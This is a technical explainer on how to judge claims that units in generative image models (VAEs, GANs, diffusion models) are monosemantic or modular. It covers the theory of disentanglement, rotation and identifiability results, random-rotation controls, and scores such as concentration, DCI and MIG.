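# Monosemantic units and modular circuits in generative image models: what counts as evidence

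## What the claims say: units, factors and circuits in image generators

Generative image models are neural networks trained on existing pictures to produce new ones. They consist of layers of simple numerical units, and training, rather than a designer, determines what each unit does. Research papers often make two claims about these models. One is that a particular unit is monosemantic, meaning that it responds to only one meaningful property of the picture, such as the colour of a wall. The other is that the network is modular, meaning that separate parts of it process separate properties. If both were true of a model, a person could change one property of its pictures by adjusting one number, or trace a recurring fault to one part of the network and repair it there. But both claims are easy to make on weak evidence, since a unit can vary with wall colour for several reasons.

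A factor is a property of an image that can vary while the others stay fixed. Researchers often work with artificial images because they know the factors exactly. The dSprites dataset, for example, consists of white shapes on a black background that vary in position, rotation, scale and shape. A unit may be a single neuron, a channel in a convolutional layer, a direction that combines many neurons, or one coordinate of a code. The kind of model largely determines which of these a claim is about.

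### How a variational autoencoder works

Much of the work on single-factor units uses the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013). An encoder network takes an image x and produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each coordinate, or latent dimension, of a short code z. The model then draws ε from a standard normal distribution for each dimension and computes z = μ + σε. A decoder network turns z back into an image. To generate a new image after training, one draws every coordinate of z from the standard normal distribution and decodes the result.

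Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the images:

E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part, the reconstruction term, is high when the decoder, given the code, assigns a high probability to the original image. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for this image, is from p(z), the standard normal distribution. For one latent dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). A dimension with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has zero divergence and carries no information. A dimension that places some image at μ = 1.5 with σ = 0.2 has a divergence of about 2.25 nats for that image (a nat is roughly 1.44 bits). Training therefore favours information in the code only where it improves the reconstruction term by more than it increases the divergence.

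Nothing in this formula refers to factors. Several variants change the model in the hope that latent dimensions will line up with factors more often:

- β-VAE multiplies the KL term by a number β, usually greater than 1, which makes information in the code more expensive.
- FactorVAE, from Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, adds a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the latent dimensions depend on one another across the whole dataset.
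- DIP-VAE, from Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, pushes the covariance matrix of the latent dimensions towards the identity matrix, so that the dimensions become uncorrelated.
- VQ-VAE, from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, swaps each output of the encoder for the nearest vector in a learned table. The code becomes a grid of table entries, and a second model, trained afterwards, learns which entries tend to occur together.

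*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) reports a small experiment that shows the kind of effect these changes can have. Each image contained one blurred dot, and only its horizontal and vertical position varied. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. Burgess and colleagues hypothesize that factors needing different amounts of precision tend to be encoded in different dimensions because the encoder gives each dimension its own noise level. With only two position factors and a black background, this is a very easy test case.

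A large β makes the pictures blurrier. Kim and Mnih explain why by splitting the average KL term into the information that the code carries about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the standard normal distribution. Raising β penalises both parts, although only the second has to do with independence between dimensions. FactorVAE leaves the first part at its usual weight. Kim and Mnih also warn that low total correlation proves little by itself, because a code that carries no information about the image has a total correlation of zero. A covariance penalty doesn't determine which factor each dimension encodes either, since one can rotate a code so that two dimensions each mix two factors and still have zero covariance. Membership in one of these families is therefore no evidence that a model's dimensions stand for single factors.

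### GANs and diffusion models

A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues proposed in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), trains two networks against each other. The generator turns a vector of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and the generator to cause more of them. Candidates for units include the coordinates of the random vector and the channels of the generator's convolutional layers. Each channel produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows where in the picture the channel is active. A standard GAN has no encoder, so there is no ready way to find the vector that would have produced a given photograph. Kumar and colleagues count this as an obstacle to disentanglement work.

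Diffusion models make images by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a picture in many steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to predict the noise in a partly noised picture. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts. In *Generative Models*, Lu (2026) calls these models the driving force behind today's leading systems. Many of them are latent diffusion models, which work on a compressed version of the picture and convert it to full size at the end. The denoising network is commonly a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the picture grid and then enlarges it again, or a transformer that handles the picture as a sequence of patches. Unlike a VAE, a diffusion model has no short code in the middle, because the starting noise has as many entries as the picture, or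 compressed picture, it produces. The natural units are channels and neurons inside the denoising network. These are active at every step, and a channel may respond to layout early on and to texture later, so researchers should specify the steps at which a claim about it holds.

### Monosemantic, polysemantic and superposed

Researchers call a unit polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated factors or concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for both cellphones and rulers. It defines monosemanticity as similarity among the inputs that make a neuron fire, which differs from the word's meaning for a latent dimension in a VAE. A neuron looks monosemantic by the similarity test if the images that activate it most strongly all show parrots, but if its activation also rises slightly for anything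 green, it fails a test that varies colour and object type separately.

According to the superposition hypothesis, a common explanation of polysemantic neurons, a network stores concepts as combinations of neurons, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons. For example, a layer with two neurons can represent three concepts with the activations (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are directions spaced evenly around a circle. The first neuron is polysemantic because its activation changes with all three concepts. The concepts can still be distinguished if only one is present at a time, because the dot product of the layer's activations with that concept's direction is about 1, while the dot product with either of the other directions is about −0.5.

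A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network for recovering such directions, trained on the activations of one layer of an already trained model. Its encoder turns the activations into a longer list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and its decoder reconstructs the original activations from that list. The simplest version minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the feature values. Other versions cap the number of active features directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* sets the cap at 20 and tries lists up to 64 times as long as the layer. The technique became popular in work on language models, and several groups have since applied it to diffusion models. But SAE features belong to the auxiliary network. If one responds only to parrots, the original layer contains a direction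 associated with parrots, but the layer's own neurons may still be polysemantic.

### Where the two vocabularies come from

The term "disentanglement" comes from the study of learned codes, where a code is disentangled if different latent dimensions represent different factors. Kim and Mnih trace the idea to Schmidhuber's 1992 work, which penalised an autoencoder when one dimension of its code could be predicted from the rest. Most early methods needed labels for the factors. InfoGAN and β-VAE, both from 2016, did not need them, and much of the later literature follows β-VAE.

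The field never settled on one definition of disentanglement. Burgess and colleagues require single latent units to be sensitive to changes in single factors and relatively insensitive to the rest, which means changing the image and observing the code. Kim and Mnih require a change in one dimension to correspond to a change in one factor, which can equally be read as changing the code and observing the image. The first test involves only the encoder, and the second only the decoder. Kim and Mnih concede that their definition is simplistic because it doesn't allow for correlated or hierarchical factors and suits synthetic data better than most realistic data.

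"Polysemantic" and "circuit" are terms from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes how early studies examined single neurons, mostly in vision networks, by analogy with the view in neuroscience that the neuron is the basic functional unit of the nervous system. Many neurons turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several kinds of thing, and researchers began studying combinations of neurons. A circuit is a set of units, and the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. Chris Olah and colleagues described circuits in convolutional vision networks. Others then applied the approach to transformers, the architecture behind language models, and traced, for instance, how GPT-2 identifies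 the indirect object of a sentence.

In image generators, a module is a circuit that processes one factor and shares little with the circuits for other factors. Circuit modularity is the degree to which a network divides up in this way, though researchers measure it with formulas that do not agree with one another. In *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025) applied these terms to six VAE architectures on five datasets. They object that the usual disentanglement scores treat the model as a black box. The objection is fair, since a score computed only from factors and codes does not measure what happens in the layers in between. Disentanglement research also usually begins with a list of factors and a code of perhaps ten numbers, while circuits researchers are more likely to face thousands of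 units and no list. They therefore have to decide what counts as one thing before "responds to one thing" has a fixed meaning.

### Four claims about one latent dimension

In a hypothetical example, a VAE with ten latent dimensions is trained on computer-drawn rooms. Each picture shows one object in front of a wall, and six factors vary: wall colour, floor colour, object colour, object size, object shape and viewing angle. Colours run along a scale from red to blue. Someone reports that dimension 7 represents wall colour. This could mean any of four things, some stricter than others.

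The claim could mean only that dimension 7 correlates with wall colour, so its mean rises across a sample of pictures as the walls get bluer. Checking this requires only labelled pictures. But a dimension that follows the average tint of the whole image would also correlate with wall colour, because the wall fills much of each picture. So would a dimension for floor colour, if blue walls in the sample mostly came with blue floors.

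A stronger reading is that dimension 7 responds to wall colour and to no other factor. To test this, one redraws the same room with different wall colours and passes each version through the encoder. Suppose the mean of dimension 7 moves from −1.5 to 1.5, but never moves by more than 0.05 when one varies each of the other five factors in turn. This rules out the average-tint explanation, because a change of floor colour would also have moved the mean. "No other factor" still covers only the factors that were varied, so if the lighting is the same in every picture, its effect is unknown. Dimension 3 may also respond to wall colour, since the claim is only about dimension 7.

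The third reading is that dimension 7 controls wall colour and nothing else. To test this, one encodes a room, changes dimension 7 by hand, leaves the other nine dimensions alone and decodes. Only the wall colour should change. Selective response does not guarantee this result, even in a model that reconstructs its images perfectly. Suppose dimension 7 equals wall colour, and dimension 3 equals object size plus half of wall colour. The decoder can recover both factors exactly: wall colour is dimension 7, and object size is dimension 3 minus half of dimension 7. Dimension 7 responds only to wall colour, but raising it by one unit by hand raises wall colour by one and shrinks the object by half a unit. Dimension 3 responds to both factors, but changing it alters only object size. Selective response and selective control therefore need separate tests. The penalties in FactorVAE and DIP-VAE discourage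 this arrangement, because the two dimensions are correlated, but do not rule it out.

Some studies separate observation from intervention. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau and colleagues first looked for channels in a GAN whose feature maps matched the image regions showing a given kind of object, such as trees. They then switched those channels off, or forced them on elsewhere in the image, to see whether trees vanished or appeared. Only this second step tests whether the channels control the trees, since matching is evidence only of correlation.

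The most demanding reading is that wall colour has its own circuit. This claim concerns the layers on either side of dimension 7, which is a single number at the narrowest point of the model. Suppose one encoder layer has 32 channels, and nine of them carry information about wall colour to dimension 7. For wall colour to have its own circuit, those nine channels must contribute little to encoding object size, floor colour and the other factors, and disabling them should disrupt the encoding of wall colour while leaving the other factors nearly intact. Even if the same nine channels also carry information about object size, dimension 7 may still respond to and control only wall colour, because later layers can separate the two. The decoder has its own channels, so it may lack a separate circuit for wall colour even if the encoder has one.

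## Choosing the unit and the factors before measuring

Under all four readings of "dimension 7 represents wall colour", we assume that dimension 7, rather than some mixture of dimensions 3 and 7, is the right unit to examine, and that wall colour belongs on the list of factors. We can't settle either question from the images. Choosing a different unit or different factors can turn a monosemantic unit into a polysemantic one even though the model generates the same images.

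### Rotating a two-dimensional code

Consider a VAE with two latent dimensions and a set of rooms in which only wall colour, a, and object size, s, vary. The factors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution. In the ideal code, z₁ = a and z₂ = s. Rotating that code by 45 degrees gives

z₁′ = (a + s)/√2 and z₂′ = (s − a)/√2.

Each new coordinate has mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is half the variance of s minus half the variance of a, which is zero, so they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian. The rotated code therefore has the same standard normal distribution as the original. The decoder can also recover a = (z₁′ − z₂′)/√2 and s = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2 and produce the same picture.

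The responses of the units do change. A response matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each factor, shows how far each unit moves when one factor rises by 1:

| Unit | Wall colour | Object size |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 0 |
| z₂ | 0 | 1 |
| z₁′ | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| z₂′ | −0.71 | 0.71 |

Each rotated unit responds equally strongly to both factors and also controls both. Manually raising z₁′ by 1 makes the wall bluer and the object larger, by 0.71 each. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove that for any rotationally symmetric prior, such as the standard normal, rotating the encoder's output and undoing the rotation in the decoder does not change the idealised training objective.

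Wall colour is still present in the rotated code, along the direction z₁′ − z₂′. Both codes therefore have a direction that encodes wall colour, but only the unrotated code has a single latent dimension that does.

### What images alone cannot settle

Rotation is a special case of a broader problem. Suppose z has d > 1 components and its density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)⋯p(z_d). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the range of z onto itself give f(z) the same distribution as z, but make every component of f(z) change with every component of z at almost every point.

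Suppose a generator makes images from factors z, and f is an invertible function that mixes those factors. A second generator can start from f(z), undo f and produce the same image. Both generators produce the same images equally often, so a training method that uses only images cannot determine which is the true one. Any code it learns therefore mixes the factors of at least one of them.

The theorem also covers distributions that a plain rotation would alter. If wall colour and object size are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, one can convert each to the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees and convert back. A room at the 84th percentile for wall colour and the 50th for size then has the code (0.76, 0.24). Each number now depends on both factors, but the two are still uniform and independent of each other.

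The proof assumes independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result without that assumption. It also places no restrictions on the generator or the images, so a particular kind of network trained on particular pictures may still favour the axes that a person would choose. Researchers call such built-in preferences inductive biases, and the theorem shows that finding those axes without labels requires them in both the model and the data.

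In practice these biases were unreliable. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants, seven datasets and six regularisation strengths, with 50 random seeds for each combination. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the initial weights. They then tried to predict each model's disentanglement scores from its settings. On average, the variant explained 37% of the variance in scores, and variant and strength together explained 59%. They attribute the rest to the seed, and a run with a good seed and poor settings often beat one with a bad seed and good settings.

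They also found no way to pick out the good runs without labels. Reconstruction error, KL divergence and estimated total correlation showed no consistent relation to the scores. Settings that had done best under one seed matched or beat a randomly chosen model 80.7% of the time on the same dataset and score. The figure fell to 59.3% on a different dataset, and to 54.9% when the score was different too.

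A single VAE whose dimension 7 follows wall colour is weak evidence about that kind of VAE. Roy and colleagues trained three seeds for each combination of architecture and dataset. If alignment occurred in half of all runs, there would be a one in eight chance that all three seeds showed it, and the same chance that none did.

### Why VAE dimensions often line up with factors

Aligned dimensions turn up regularly on the standard datasets, though they would be rare if every rotation were equally good. The encoder sets a separate σ for each dimension, so the noise has a diagonal covariance matrix, with no correlation between dimensions. Rolínek and colleagues assume that designers chose this mainly for convenience, and show that it makes some rotations better than others, which explains why aligned dimensions are common.

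1. Soon after training starts, each latent dimension is either active, with σ far below 1, or passive, which means that it contains only noise and the decoder ignores it. For an active dimension, the KL cost of the noise is then roughly −ln σ. Holding the total cost fixed therefore fixes the product of the σs, so the model has a limited budget of precision to divide among its dimensions.
2. The noise spoils the reconstruction. Let c_j be the column of numbers that records how much each pixel changes per unit of change in dimension j. These columns make up the decoder's Jacobian matrix, J. For small noise, the expected squared error is the sum of ‖c_j‖²σ_j² over the active dimensions.
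3. With the product of the σs fixed, this sum is smallest when all its terms are equal. Dimensions with a large effect on the picture therefore get less noise. The error that remains depends on the product of the column lengths.
4. Rotating the code changes the column lengths but not the volume of the box that the columns span. The product of the lengths is never less than this volume, and equals it only when the columns are at right angles. So the error is lowest when each dimension changes the picture in a direction orthogonal to the others.

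Rolínek and colleagues give an example with a three-pixel picture whose pixels are 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. The squared column lengths are 50 and 3, so the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3) ≈ 24.5, in units of σₓσᵧ. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error rises to 52.4. The original columns are not quite orthogonal, with a dot product of −4. Turning the original axes by about five degrees makes the columns orthogonal and lowers the error to 23.2. If x and y were the labelled factors, training would settle on slightly different axes, because it favours axes whose effects on the pixels are orthogonal, whatever the labels are.

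The argument also doesn't always determine a single orientation. If two columns are orthogonal and equally long, they remain so under every rotation, and every orientation has the same loss. Horizontal and vertical position are close to this case, since moving a small square one pixel to the right changes the picture as much as moving it one pixel down.

To test the explanation, Rolínek and colleagues replaced the β-VAE's diagonal covariance matrix with a full one. On dSprites, this lowered the average disentanglement score from 0.33 to 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder. The diagonal matrix matters, but 0.33 is still far from one factor per dimension.

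Later work made the link more exact. *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs* (2020) relates the best noise covariance to the decoder's Jacobian, and Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact identity for the optimum. With v for the assumed pixel noise and Σ for the covariance of the code, it reads

Σ⁻¹ = I + (1/βv) · E[JᵀJ − R],

where R combines the current reconstruction error with the curvature of the decoder. The entries of JᵀJ are the dot products of the Jacobian's columns. An encoder with a full covariance matrix can match whatever the right-hand side happens to be. A diagonal encoder can match it only if the right-hand side is diagonal too, so training gains by reshaping the decoder until it nearly is.

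Allen also proves that the distribution of a decoder's pictures splits into independent one-dimensional parts, one per latent dimension, only if the decoder meets two conditions. The dimensions must have orthogonal effects, and the strength of one dimension's effect must not depend on the setting of any other. Two models that fit the same data and meet both conditions have the same components up to order and sign, except in some degenerate cases. But the identity concerns an average over noisy codes, and a sum of two matrices can be diagonal when neither matrix is. Allen suggests that these gaps may explain why disentanglement is inconsistent in practice. Ordinary factors can also violate the second condition. If an object's area doubles, a change in its colour affects twice as many pixels, so the column for object colour becomes √2 times as long.

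Orthogonal axes match the labelled factors only if the images vary in the right way. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, made small changes to every image in dSprites and 3DShapes, a dataset of computer-drawn rooms. The changes preserved all the factors but altered the directions in which neighbouring images differ most. The leading VAE variants then failed to disentangle the factors, while a different kind of method, which relies on the order of images in time, did as well as before. High scores on the original datasets are therefore partly due to the datasets themselves.

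The newest version of the theory drops the assumption that factors are independent. Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, define factors as properties with orthogonal effects on the image, and require every combination of factor values to be possible. Under these and some technical conditions, images alone determine the factors, up to their order and a rescaling of each. They tested this by training 720 normalizing flows, which are generative models with invertible layers, on artificial data that met the conditions. Flows trained with a penalty for non-orthogonal effects often recovered the factors almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were independent. Those trained without the penalty fitted the data but did not recover the factors.

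Simon and colleagues also repeated the removal test on images, with ten seeds. They gave a β-VAE a more flexible noise distribution, which should have made independence easier to achieve. Its average score on DCI disentanglement, a common measure, fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. Independence alone evidently does not produce the alignment. Their theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, although they present it as a challenge, because orthogonal effects are the kind of assumption about model and data that Locatello and colleagues found necessary. Nobody has shown that the factors people care about in photographs have orthogonal effects.

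### When ordinary neurons specialise

The argument from encoder noise applies to latent dimensions. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) offers a theory for the neurons inside a network. In this theory, neurons cannot have negative activity, and training keeps both activity and weights small. Many artificial networks similarly use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and weight decay, which shrinks the weights.

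Suppose two uncorrelated factors each range from −1 to 1 with an average of 0. A neuron that adds them needs a constant offset, or bias, to keep its activity from falling below zero. If the factors sometimes reach −1 together, the bias must be 2, which adds 2² = 4 to the average squared activity, the measure of energy. Two neurons that each encode one factor need a bias of 1 each, which adds 1² + 1² = 2, so specialising uses less energy. But if low values never coincide, so that the sum never drops below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2. This adds 1.44, so mixing uses less energy. The remaining energy terms are equal in the two arrangements.

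The result depends on the joint range of the factors, especially its corners, where both factors are at an extreme. Dorrell and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder of this kind, if all the corners occur in the data, each neuron in the optimal code encodes at most one factor, even when the factors are correlated. Their exact condition is less strict but equally sharp. In one dataset they built, removing a single point switched the optimal code from one with no mixed neurons to one with neurons that encode both factors.

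The pattern also held in nonlinear networks, including an autoencoder trained on realistic computer-drawn images. Removing corner combinations caused far more mixing than adding a similar amount of statistical dependence while keeping every combination. However, the proofs assume perfect reconstruction. When training allows some loss of accuracy in exchange for lower energy, very rare combinations don't affect what the network learns, so adding a few images with corner combinations may make no difference.

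This theory and that of Simon and colleagues concern different units and use different mathematics, but both require a condition on joint range instead of independence. Correlation still causes trouble for ordinary VAEs. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) found that existing methods failed to separate correlated factors across 4,260 models, although a few labels were enough to realign the mixed dimensions after training. One would expect this failure from the standard normal prior, which penalises two dimensions that faithfully carry two correlated factors. The flows of Simon and colleagues avoided the penalty by also learning the distribution of the code.

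### Which factors belong on the list

In synthetic datasets such as dSprites and 3DShapes, the factors are independent by design, and it is easy to redraw a scene with one factor changed. In photographs of faces, the attributes are correlated, and nobody can photograph the same person again with only their age changed. CelebA, one of the five datasets in the study by Roy and colleagues, consists of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels for attributes such as smiling.

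Suppose 80% of the women in a sample and 15% of the men have long hair. If a unit responds only to hair length, its average response will differ between women and men by 65% of the gap between its responses to long and short hair. In a table of correlations, it would look like a unit for both hair length and gender. Comparing long-haired with short-haired faces within each gender removes the false link, but only if the sample contains both kinds of face. If no woman in the sample has a beard, no statistic can separate a response to beards in women from a response to gender.

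Leaving a factor off the list can also make a unit that encodes one factor look mixed. Dorrell and colleagues simulated an agent that kept track of three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron encoded the position of one object. An experimenter who knew of only two objects would have concluded that the neurons for the third were mixed. For images of faces, the missing factor could be lighting, camera angle or image quality.

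Symmetry can also make rotation labels misleading. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so images labeled 10° and 100° can be identical, and no unit can respond differently to them. An ellipse repeats every 180°, and an irregular shape only after a full turn. A low score for rotation may therefore reflect the labels rather than the model. Even without symmetry, angles wrap around at 360°, so a single dimension that encodes rotation must jump somewhere. Two dimensions that encode the sine and cosine of the angle avoid the jump. Each responds to only one factor, but the code will score lower on a metric designed for one dimension per factor.

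The hardest cases are factors with several equally sensible definitions. A colour can be described by its red, green and blue channels, or by its hue, saturation and brightness. If brightness is the average of the three channels, dimming a wall from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) keeps its hue but halves every channel, so a unit that follows brightness looks polysemantic on a list of red, green and blue. Repainting the wall from (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) changes its hue but keeps its brightness at 0.4. A unit that follows red responds to both this change and the dimming, so it looks polysemantic on a list of hue, saturation and brightness. Each unit is monosemantic on the other list.

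Simon and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a ball on a field, whose position can be described by x and y coordinates or by a distance and an angle. They prefer the description in which every combination of values can occur. On a rectangular field that is x and y, but on a curved quarter of a running track it is distance from the centre and angle, because many combinations of x and y lie off the track. The preferred description therefore depends on how the data were sampled. For colour, the rule favours red, green and blue if the dataset fills the whole cube of their values, and hue and brightness if it varies the hue at a fixed set of brightness levels. Neither list is the true one, so a paper has to name the one it used.

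### The random-rotation control

Researchers can test directly whether a network's own axes are special. *Network Dissection* (2017) reports such a test on AlexNet, an early image classifier, here trained to recognise scenes. The units were channels in its fifth convolutional layer. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) describe the scoring in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They marked the places where a channel's activation was in its top 0.5% and compared them with regions labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap, divided by the combined area, exceeded 0.04. The layer's score was the number of different concepts with a detector.

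The control multiplies the layer's activations by a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates them and may also reflect them. This loses no information, because a later layer could undo it. *Network Dissection* found that the rotated units matched 80% fewer concepts than the original channels. If interpretable directions were common, the two counts would be about the same. Training had aligned concepts with individual channels, which fits the theory of Dorrell and colleagues, since ReLU acts on each channel separately.

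The number of concepts a layer has detectors for means little without the number after a random rotation of its channels. In one layer of one classifier, rotation reduced that number by 80%. At that rate, a layer with detectors for 50 concepts would still have detectors for about 10 after rotation. The rate may differ in a GAN or diffusion model, so each needs its own test. The control also depends on which concepts are labeled. As Zhou and colleagues point out, a channel that matches an unlabeled concept scores badly.

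To get a null baseline for a VAE, one can take the encoder's means for many images, leave out the passive dimensions, apply many random rotations and recompute the selectivity after each one. The baseline is the selectivity to expect when the axes are not special. In the example with wall colour and object size, a random rotation gives a unit squared responses of cos²θ and sin²θ for an angle θ. The larger of the two averages ½ + 1/π, or about 0.82, so a unit with 80% of its squared response to wall colour is no more selective than expected by chance. The baseline falls as the number of active dimensions and factors grows.

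### What to fix in advance

Ten dimensions and six factors give 60 pairs to inspect, or 120 if each factor has two possible definitions. Some pair will probably look clean, so a clean pair counts as evidence only if the researcher chose the dimension, the factor and its definition before seeing the results.

The definition of the unit has to include how to read its value. In a VAE, this value can be the mean μ or the noisy sample z. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally made the dimensions of the samples less correlated but those of the means more correlated, except in one variant of DIP-VAE. Most studies analyse the means. For a channel, the definition should specify the layer, how to reduce its feature map to one number and, in a diffusion model, the denoising steps.

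For each factor, the plan should give the coordinate system, the range and the treatment of symmetries. A table of how often each combination of values occurs will show which pairs of factors the data cannot separate, and the study should not claim that a unit is selective for one factor in such a pair over the other. The plan should also list properties that vary but have no labels.

The plan should also specify the number of seeds, the rule for choosing among runs, the number of random rotations and the threshold for calling a unit monosemantic. A researcher who uses labels to choose the best of 50 runs should report the scores of all 50, because the labels helped select the result.

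## Measuring how selectively a unit responds

After choosing the units and factors, researchers can measure selectivity by changing one factor at a time and recording how much each unit's value changes. These measurements form the response matrix. Most scores for latent dimensions are short formulas applied to a row or column of this matrix, so a mistake in building it affects all of those scores.

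### Building the response matrix

Roy and colleagues take an image x, make a copy x̃ in which one factor has a new value, and subtract one encoding from the other: Δz = E(x̃) − E(x). The result has one entry per latent dimension. For the VAE trained on rooms, one would do this with several hundred rooms for each factor and collect the averages in a matrix. The entry in row i and column k is the average absolute change in dimension i when factor k changes. The changes have to be absolute because, if walls turn redder as often as they turn bluer, the signed changes in a dimension that follows wall colour average out to zero.

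It is less obvious how large each change should be. Suppose wall colour has ten labelled levels and object size has three, and one step of either moves dimension 7 by 0.2. The responses are equal per step, but over the full range wall colour moves the dimension by 1.8 and object size by only 0.4. One remedy is to change each factor by one standard deviation. If all levels are equally common, that is 2.87 steps for wall colour and 0.82 for object size, so the responses become 0.57 and 0.16, and wall colour accounts for 78% of the total. The values of object shape have no order, so it has no standard deviation. For factors like this, one can redraw the value at random from the dataset and average the response over many redraws. Applied to wall colour and object size, this method gives wall colour 79% of the total.

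*Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly tabular data. It shifts each group of features by 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations and averages the responses. Using several shift sizes also shows whether a response grows in proportion to the change. In the paper's fully connected encoders, responses were nearly proportional, with R² above 0.96. By contrast, if a unit reacted only to the bluest walls, its row would depend heavily on the size of the shift.

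### Scores for one unit and scores for a whole code

Dividing a row by its sum gives the unit's response shares, p₁ to p_K for K factors. Two scores summarise how unequal the shares are:

concentration = K · Σ pₖ²

entropy score = 1 − H / ln K, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Concentration runs from 1 to K and the entropy score from 0 to 1. Both rise as a unit becomes more selective, so anyone who reports concentration as a measure of polysemanticity has the direction reversed. For the room model without viewing angle, which leaves five factors, three simple units score as follows:

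| Response shares | Concentration | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 2.5 | 0.57 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

The two scores can rank units differently. A unit with 85% of its response on wall colour and 3.75% on each of the other four factors has a concentration of 3.64 and an entropy score of 0.61. A unit with 80% on wall colour and 20% on floor colour has a concentration of 3.40 and an entropy score of 0.69. Many small responses, which measurement noise can produce, lower the entropy score more than the concentration.

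The entropy score comes from the DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) measures. DCI disentanglement averages the entropy scores of all units, weighting each unit by its share of the matrix total. This average can be high even if dimension 7 is mixed.

Completeness applies the same formula to a column of the matrix, replacing K with the number of units. It is high when few units respond to a factor. Suppose two of ten dimensions respond only to wall colour, and equally strongly. Each has a concentration of 5 and an entropy score of 1, so both are monosemantic. But the completeness for wall colour is 1 − ln 2 / ln 10, or 0.70. With five such dimensions, it would be 0.30.

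The mutual information gap (MIG) is also calculated for one factor at a time. Mutual information measures how much knowing a dimension's value reduces uncertainty about the factor. The gap is the difference between the two highest mutual information values among the dimensions, divided by the factor's entropy. The published score is the average gap across factors. If two monosemantic dimensions carry the same information about wall colour, the gap for wall colour is zero.

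A high gap doesn't guarantee monosemantic units either. For example, one dimension of a face model might equal smiling plus twice glasses, where each factor is 0 or 1. Each of its four possible values identifies both factors. If no other dimension carries information about them, both factors have a gap and a completeness of 1, although the dimension's response shares are one third for smiling and two thirds for glasses.

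| Score | Computed from | Describes |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | one row | one unit |
| Entropy score | one row | one unit |
| DCI disentanglement | all rows, weighted | the whole code |
| Completeness | one column, then averaged | one factor, then the whole code |
| MIG | the top two units for each factor, then averaged | one factor, then the whole code |

Researchers usually fill the matrix for DCI without intervening on images. They train a predictor for each factor, with the latent dimensions as inputs, and enter the importance of each dimension to each predictor. This requires only labelled images, so it works for photographs, but it can make a selective unit look unselective, and vice versa. In the earlier example, dimension 7 equals wall colour and dimension 3 equals object size plus half of wall colour. Intervening on the images shows that dimension 7 responds only to wall colour,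 which gives it an entropy score of 1. But predicting object size requires subtracting half of dimension 7 from dimension 3. Dimension 7 then has weights of 1 for wall colour and 0.5 for object size, and with only these two factors its score falls to 0.08. Dimension 3's score rises from 0.08 to 1. A DCI score is therefore hard to interpret without a description of how the matrix was filled.

### Untested factors and dead units

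If dimension 7 responds equally to wall colour and lighting, but the lighting never changes, the dimension's shares are (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and it gets the highest possible scores.

Adding factors can also mislead, because it can raise a unit's scores when the unit hasn't changed. A unit that responds equally to two factors has a concentration of 2.5 and an entropy score of 0.57 when there are five factors, but 5 and 0.70 when there are ten. Dividing K by the concentration avoids this and gives the effective number of factors to which the unit responds, which is 2 in both cases.

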